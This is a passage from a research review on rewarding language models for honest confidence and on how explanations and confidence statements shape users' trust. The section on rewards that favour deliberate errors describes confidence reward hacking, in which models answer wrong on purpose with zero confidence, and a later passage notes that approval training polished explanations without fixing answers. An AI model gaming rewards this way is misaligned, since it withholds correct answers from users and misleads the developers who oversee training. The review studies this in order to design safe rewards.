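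Both findings can be true. The correctness-trained model in the study by Damani and colleagues averaged only 92 tokens per question in its training domain, too few to explore many alternatives. Longer reasoning may give a model better evidence about whether its answer is right, even though an outcome reward doesn't favour reporting that evidence honestly. The reasoning model in the TriviaQA example still rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

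### A reward for honest confidence

The method that Damani and colleagues propose is RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual one minus the Brier score of that single answer:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

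Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, its reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If the model claims certainty, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. An outcome reward would average 0.60 in both cases.

For an answer with probability p of being right and a stated confidence of q,

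average reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's chance of being right, so the model earns the most on average by reporting q = p. Its average reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09. In theory, then, the calibration penalty does not reduce accuracy.

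The probability p depends on the information the model has. The claim that Robin Williams is alive is false, but a model with conflicting evidence about it in its weights can still be right about 60% of the time on questions where its evidence is similarly mixed.

### Rewards that favour deliberate errors

Small changes to the formula can undo this result. The table gives the average reward under RLCR and three similar rewards when the model tries to answer correctly and states its confidence honestly. A log penalty uses the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

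| Reward | 60% chance of being right | 30% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Correctness plus log penalty | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | −0.21 |

In every row, the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right, so each reward encourages calibration. But a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero is also perfectly calibrated, and it earns 0 in every row, so the model would earn more by giving one wherever the table shows a negative number.

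If the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier penalty, an honest attempt earns p × [1 − k(1 − p)] on average, where p is the model's chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. An honest attempt never earns less than this if k is 1 or less, so RLCR, with k = 1, uses the largest penalty of this form that never makes deliberate error the better choice. If k is 2, deliberate error earns more whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. With correctness plus the log penalty, the threshold is about 65%. With the Brier penalty alone, without the correctness reward, deliberate error earns more unless the model is certain to be right.

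Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They set three conditions for a safe reward:

- Higher stated confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one.
- Whatever the chance of being right, stating that chance must earn the most on average.
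- The average reward for an honest answer must rise with its chance of being right, so that a better attempt always pays.

A reward that meets the first two conditions also meets the third if, at a stated confidence of zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes this test because both earn 0. With the doubled penalty, the reward fails because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0.

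The researchers then trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights under many rewards. The table shows its accuracy on two collections of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In the modified HotpotQA set, they removed two paragraphs at random from each question, which makes the question harder if the model needed those paragraphs to answer it.

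| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log penalty | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

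A log penalty alone reduced accuracy to almost nothing. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy modified HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, as the theory suggests. By the end of training under an unsafe reward, a model might reply "Unknown" with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss failures limited to some questions, because overall accuracy may still rise during training.

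The theory predicts less well how much damage an unsafe reward will do. The doubled penalty wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but barely affected results on BigMath, even though the model got only a third of the hard problems right. A log penalty caused no visible harm when the researchers scaled it down to about a fifth. They note that clipping stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 makes the scaled-down penalty safe in theory as well.

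Even a safe reward can train a model poorly. One reward that meets all three conditions penalises confident errors far more than RLCR does. A wrong answer with 99% confidence earns about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. Accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1% with this reward. The conditions determine which behaviour earns the most, but a model may not learn that behaviour in training.

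### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. The researchers kept eight paragraphs per question, including both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. The new tasks in the table are six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

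| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

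On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also did slightly better than the second model, which had the same number of weights and whose only task was to predict whether an answer was right.

The gains carried over only partly to the new tasks, where calibration error was still 0.21. An AUROC of 0.68 is well above chance, but in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, reaching a 5% error rate meant discarding about half of the correct answers even at a slightly higher AUROC. The model's confidence scores were also inconsistent at times. If it gives "yes" a confidence of 80% in one attempt at a question and "no" 70% in another, at least one of the numbers is too high. Damani and colleagues added up its confidences in different answers to the same question. The totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it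 elsewhere, though by less than for the correctness-trained model.

The improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip its analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the length of its replies by more than half.

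A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. The researchers first fine-tuned one variant on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with RLCR. This variant had the lowest calibration error on new tasks (0.18, against 0.25 for plain RLCR), but its accuracy on them was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 47.8% for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier abilities.

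Later studies mostly found a larger loss of accuracy. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3, a newer model with 8 billion weights, three times with each method. RLCR averaged 68.2% in mathematics and 55.3% in programming, compared with 70.6% and 58.1% for a correctness reward. In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the difference in mathematics was 2 points for a Qwen model and 7 for one based on Llama. The proof that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible behaviour under the reward, whereas these experiments measure what a limited amount of training achieved.

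### Too few levels of confidence

RLCR can only reward confidence values that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

In reinforcement learning, the pressure to change the probability of a particular output is proportional to how often the model produces it:

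change for a confidence value ∝ its probability × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

Suppose a model gives its confidence as 95% on 99 attempts out of 100 and as 40% on the other one. Even if 40% matches its actual chance of being right and would get a much higher reward, that answer comes up too rarely for training to make it more likely quickly. The easiest improvement is to shift a model between confidence levels it already gives often, for example from 95% to 85%. This can bring average confidence closer to average accuracy without giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

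The researchers saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3 with RLCR. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The problem was partial, since the finished model still had a higher AUROC than the untrained one across eight mathematics tests (0.82 against 0.72).

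Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + ½ × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong)

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model trains on the whole range. It learns the target confidence for every answer but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to produce faulty reasoning.

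| Training | Mathematics: calibration error | Mathematics: AUROC | New tasks: calibration error | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose by nearly two points in both settings. CalibSFT also improved the average calibration error and AUROC of four other confidence-training methods. Discrimination on new tasks improved much less than calibration, so the method corrected the model's general level of confidence more than it improved the model's ability to pick out wrong answers.

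### Confidence read from token probabilities

A model doesn't have to write its confidence as a number. Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and read the model's probabilities for them after the answer:

confidence = p(high) ÷ [p(high) + p(low)]

This value can vary continuously, and training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better number. The method, CREDO, also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs sharply from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

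The finer scale makes it easier to choose which answers to withhold. In mathematics, the RLCR model's stated numbers allowed only 15 cut-offs, compared with 372 for CREDO. Among the more confident half of the answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. In programming, the figures were 88.5% and 80.9%. Part of this advantage comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give a similar confidence estimate without reinforcement learning. The model solves each problem several times, then trains on two tasks. It learns to imitate its correct solutions, and to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct, using both right and wrong solutions. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" then serves as its confidence. Self-training usually discards the wrong solutions, so the model never practises recognising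 its failures.

EpiCaR matched the accuracy of ordinary self-training on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model (49.8% against 49.5%), raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.80 and cut calibration error from 0.18 to 0.13. It worked less well on small models. On the 1.7-billion-weight model, it raised AUROC from 0.43 to 0.64 but more than doubled calibration error, from 0.12 to 0.30.

### Matching confidence to the model's own consistency

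All the methods so far compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), instead compares confidence mainly with the model's consistency. Confidence should be high if the model gives the same answer nearly every time someone asks, and low if its answers vary. The researchers call this faithful calibration, and they call the comparison with accuracy factual calibration.

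Faithful and factual calibration can require different confidence levels. Suppose a model answers the Genie question 20 times and says 18 times that the voice actor is alive. Stating 90% confidence is faithful because it matches how consistently the model gives that answer, but the answer is false. Factual calibration would require a lower number on questions where the model is consistently wrong. Faithful calibration can therefore reveal when a model's answers vary, but not when they are consistently wrong. Its advantage is that researchers can measure consistency without an answer key.

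The model learns to attach a confidence score to each sentence of its reply. The main part of the reward depends on how well these scores match how consistent the claims are across samples. Smaller parts depend on correctness, factual calibration and format, so this training does use an answer key.

The metacognitive feedback is a further step, in which the model predicts how well its numbers match. The prediction earns a score:

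self-assessment score = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

where "match" is the share of sentences whose confidence is close enough to the measured consistency. If a reply's numbers are more faithful than average for the group, training multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 plus this score. Suppose 80% of the sentences match. A prediction of 80% gives a multiplier of 2, while a prediction of 20% gives 1.64. Among replies with good confidence numbers, training thus favours those whose quality the model also judged correctly.

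The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten question sets that also covered mathematics and science. Faithfulness is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1: faithfulness | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Qwen3: faithfulness | Qwen3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
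| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The multiplier made a moderate difference for Llama and a very large one for Qwen3. The result also depended on the training questions. The researchers had the model rate how well its wording matched its confidence, then kept the questions with the highest and lowest scores. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3 still reached a faithfulness of 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%.

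In a second stage, another model rewrote the numbers as phrases people use to express doubt, and the resulting text scored 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, scored 0.61 and 0.70 on their own wording, even with prompts designed to help. Both were far more accurate than the small models, at 69% and 78%, so a model can describe its uncertainty well and still often be wrong.

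Better faithfulness did not always bring a model's consistency closer to the correctness of its answers. For Llama, Liu and colleagues measured the squared gap between the two, which fell from 0.33 to 0.20 without the multiplier but only to 0.26 with it. They caution that better self-assessment does not replace verification.

### Confidence in the answer and in the reasoning

A confidence score helps a user decide how far to rely on an answer, but it doesn't correct the explanation or show which step is wrong. If a model outputs the false claim that the Genie's voice actor is alive and adds "40% confident", the reader knows to check. But the number doesn't show whether the doubtful step is that Robin Williams voiced the character or that he is still living. The analysis that an RLCR model writes before its confidence score might identify the weak step, but the reward depends only on the answer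 and the score, so an analysis that identifies the wrong step can receive the same reward.

Lee and Lee train the model to state two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward. This penalty grows with the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

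In mathematics, a Qwen2.5 model trained in this way was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for a correctness reward. Its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR. Adding the extra number therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost with RLCR and reduced overconfidence. On new tasks, calibration error was also lower (0.16 against 0.20), but the extra number did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC was 0.54 for both methods, only slightly better than chance.

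Lee and Lee also report that the model's confidence in its reasoning became a better guide to whether the reasoning was sound. A language model judged the soundness, and they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. Nothing checked the reasoning during training, so under RL-ARC the pencil solution whose two errors cancel out would earn the full reward of 1 if the model stated 100% confidence in both the answer and the reasoning.

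## What explanations and stated confidence do to users' trust

A confidence score or a sound explanation helps users only if it changes which answers they accept. Users may skip it, misread it, or respond to its length and tone instead of its content. Several experiments have measured what people do with explanations and expressions of doubt, but most used existing models rather than models trained on error feedback.

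### Judging answers to hard science problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow a scientific argument but could rarely solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose the problems so that half of its answers were wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

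The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning chain, a short summary of the chain, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. After DeepSeek-R1 had answered, a second model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations.

In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 correctly evaluated the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2 as π²/4 − 2. The arguments for this answer give the derivation. The arguments against it only list mistakes that somebody could make, such as a wrong sign that would lead to π²/4 + 2, because there is no actual error to point out. Arguments against a wrong answer can be more useful. For the Genie question, a note that the answer depends on whether Robin Williams is still alive would give the reader a fact to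 look up.

The table gives the results. False trust is again the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| Explanation | All answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning chain | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
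| One-sided | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper gives slightly different figures for right answers accepted in another table, which allow a check on the column for wrong answers. Because half the answers were wrong,

wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted + 1 − 2 × share of correct judgements

For the reasoning chain, this is 0.760 + 1 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% with no explanation, 52% with a summary, 58% with a one-sided explanation and 47% with a two-sided one. The two sets of figures differ by little more than a percentage point.

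Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while reasoning chains and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not an answer is correct. With a reasoning chain, participants accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost the same share of the wrong ones. They judged as many answers correctly as the group with two-sided explanations. The introduction also says that reasoning chains and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. One-sided explanations come closest to persuading people regardless of correctness, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

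The samples are too small to rank the explanations. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points. Acceptance of wrong answers was 7 points lower with two-sided explanations, which is well within that margin. Acceptance of right answers was 15 points higher with reasoning chains, which just exceeds it, but the true margin is probably wider because each person judged several answers. A study would need nearly 200 people per group to detect a 7-point drop reliably.

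Participants also reported how familiar each problem was. On problems they could not solve, they judged correctly most often with the reasoning chain (58.9%, compared with 46.7% without an explanation). On problems they might have solved with more time, they did best with the two-sided explanation (64.0% against 47.4%). When they said they knew the answer, they did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with a two-sided one (61.5%), although the 61.5% may rest on as few as 13 judgements.

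Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning chain helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right, compared with 44% in the second. Answers with helpful-seeming chains were therefore slightly more likely to be right, but the 11-point difference in correctness was much smaller than the 51-point difference in acceptance. Participants rated the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote them after the AI had answered.

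### Sources and contradictions

A larger experiment gives a firmer estimate of the effect of ordinary explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study had answered each question correctly, so wrong answers tended to seem plausible.

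Participants saw replies from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each reply included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
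| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 points when it was wrong. One-sided explanations in the study by Palod and colleagues produced similar increases (14 and 4 points). Kim and colleagues' explanations also argued for a single answer, since they produced them by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct.

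Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers, both right and wrong, and less inclined to investigate further. When no sources were given, explanations reduced the share who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

These results also show a weakness of false trust as a measure. Without sources, adding an explanation led participants to accept more wrong answers, yet false trust fell from about 54% to 51% because their acceptance of right answers rose even more. A developer who reported only false trust could therefore present an explanation as an improvement even though it misled more people.

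Unlike explanations, sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one gave the correct answer 37% of the time and accepted Theta's answer the other 63%. Those who ignored the links were correct 24% of the time. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between those who did and those who didn't. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which may not be true of sources in ordinary use.

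Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Theta's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers didn't vary the contradictions experimentally, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

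Corrected reasoning chains contain fewer contradictions. Training on error feedback therefore tends to make explanations more consistent, and users benefit if it also corrects the answer. But if only the explanation improves, as happened with approval training in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers lose a warning sign they could notice without outside knowledge.

### Reading a model's reasoning

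People who read a model's reasoning may also misjudge their own performance. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, an American law school admission test, while chatting with an AI model. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw its full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer. The AI models would have scored five out of ten on their own.

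| Measure | Answer only | Full reasoning chain | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The comparison between the answer-only and summary groups is cleaner because both used GPT-5. The summary increased trust but had no detectable effect on the number of problems solved. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the extra trust was unwarranted, because it was caused by a change in presentation rather than in the model's trustworthiness.

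The full-chain group solved fewer problems and overestimated its score the most, but the chain may not be the cause. This group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see the model's final answer. Fernandes and colleagues had checked that both models performed equally well on these problems, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, which one model may have answered better than the other.

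Participants in all three groups had trouble judging their own answers. The AUROC of their confidence was only 0.56 to 0.59, and their estimates of their total scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

The researchers had hidden the answer in the full-chain group to encourage people to reason for themselves first. Only 21% of that group said they worked out an answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning, while 35% said they mostly took the model's answers. In the summary group, the figures were 29% and 28%. One participant reasoned through the problem while the model was still producing its chain, then checked the model's logic against their own. Others found the chains too long or confusing, and some asked the model to shorten them.

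Some participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reported that, while looking for errors in reasoning chains, they lost track of how a conclusion followed from its premises, especially when the chain branched or corrected itself. Participants checked claims against their own knowledge or a web search, and one wanted a tool that "reviews each step and flags possible errors". A step grader could do this, but step graders often miss flaws when the final answer is right.

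Reasoning chains that are good for training can be hard for people to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of chain as training data and had people rate them. Models became most accurate after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's chains, but people found these the hardest to understand and the most frustrating. People rated correct chains generated by an algorithm the most readable, but these improved the models least. Developers may therefore need to write explanations for users separately from the reasoning they use in training, and test those explanations on people.

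### An experiment in which explanations helped

Explanations can help people who have the information to work out an answer but don't know how to use it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM4Trust* with 20 volunteers who had basic mathematical knowledge. For each of 12 questions, participants saw a network of people and how much some of them trusted one another, and estimated how much one person would trust another. They answered the questions once with a model's reasoning and once without it. With the reasoning, their accuracy improved by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

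The researchers hid the model's final answer so that participants would read the reasoning carefully. Participants could check each step against the network in front of them and perhaps learn a method for similar questions. A reader of the false Genie explanation is given an answer along with it and has nothing comparable to check the explanation against.

The study is small, and seeing each question twice may have helped participants, depending on the order. It also doesn't show whether people would have accepted a wrong answer from the model, because they never saw one presented as the model's answer, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong answers. It suggests reasoning is more useful when it helps people do the task themselves.

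### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A model may have useful information about whether its answer is right that does not reach the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measured this gap with 301 participants and three models: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants saw answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions with the models' usual explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, taken from token probabilities that participants did not see.

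The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC values between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also generally overestimated the answers' reliability. The usual explanations therefore conveyed little of the information available inside the models.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. Different participants saw the correct answer, their velocity, introduced with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and followed by a long explanation, a short one or none.

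People trusted answers less when the wording expressed more doubt. They trusted answers with long explanations most, followed by those with short explanations and then those with only a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of confidence alone. A reward based on human approval could therefore favour longer explanations even when they don't help users judge the answer.

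The researchers then simulated a system that chooses its wording according to the model's confidence. For each question, they kept only the ratings from participants who had happened to see the matching wording, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but some gap between people and models remained.

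This is good evidence that ordinary wording can convey a model's confidence. But nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. Over time, users of such a system might learn what "somewhat sure" means in practice, or start ignoring the phrase.

When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants estimated the models' reliability better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have been right about 20% of the time (0.61 × 1/3), so participants had some relevant knowledge, but not enough to outperform the model. Recognising that an answer is doubtful helps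 most when the user can look it up, ask someone else or put off the decision.

### Which steps researchers have tested on people

For error feedback to help users better decide when to trust a model, training must improve the model's answers or its assessment of them. That assessment must also appear in what the user sees, and the user must understand it and act on it.

Researchers can test the first step without users by comparing the model's answers, verdicts or confidence with an answer key. The experiments with Theta and the science problems tested how people respond to different explanations and sources, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested whether people understand expressions of doubt. None of these studies tested the whole sequence by giving users a model before and after training on error feedback.

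The experiment by Wen and colleagues came closest, because people judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. But the training used only approval and right-or-wrong marks as feedback, so the experiment didn't test written critiques, step grades or trained confidence.

Researchers could test the effect on users directly by showing one group a model's answers from before training and another group its answers from afterwards. A third group could see the trained model's answers without its confidence scores or flags. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the displayed confidence helps users, separately from any improvement in the answers. The researchers would need to report how many right and how many wrong answers each group accepted, because either number alone can mislead.

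The quality of the confidence score also limits the benefit. The RLCR model of Damani and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.68 on new tasks, lower than the models in the wording experiment had before anyone adjusted their explanations. A user who relied entirely on RLCR's score could do no better than 0.68. That would still be better than the 0.59 or 0.60 that people achieved with ordinary explanations, but the tasks differed, so this comparison is rough.

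### When visible doubt costs users correct answers

A user who becomes more suspicious of every answer will accept fewer wrong ones but also fewer right ones. In the cart experiment, "I am not sure" reduced people's confidence whether or not the answer was correct, so a model that often attaches the phrase to right answers will discourage people from using them. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, who tried several ways of reducing overreliance on language models. The methods reduced overreliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

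The balance depends on how accurate the model is. In the science experiment, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted about 7 points fewer of the wrong answers than people who saw reasoning chains, and also about 7 points fewer of the right ones. With half the answers wrong, these effects cancelled out. Suppose the same rates applied to a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
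|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning chain | 67.5 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Two-sided | 60.9 | 29.1 | 4.7 |

The two-sided explanations would prevent less than one wrong acceptance per 100 questions but lead people to reject nearly seven more right answers. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The calculation is only an illustration, because the original differences could be due to chance and people would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be accurate. But the problem applies to any warning that doesn't distinguish well between right and wrong answers, and it grows as models improve.

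A numerical confidence score lets users weigh these costs for themselves. If accepting a wrong answer costs H and rejecting a right one costs B, a user should accept when

probability of being right > H ÷ (H + B)

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be in a trivia game, the threshold for accepting an answer is a 50% chance that it is right. If accepting a wrong drug dose is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 95%. A user can't tell from "I am somewhat sure" which side of either threshold the answer is on.

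A confidence score helps users decide whether to rely on an answer only if it is well calibrated and differs between right and wrong answers. Even then, users may not make better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that displaying an AI system's confidence brought people's trust closer to its reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. Palod and colleagues attribute this to people's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones when their confidence scores are similar. To tell them apart, users need other evidence, such as a reliable source or an explanation that identifies a fact to check.
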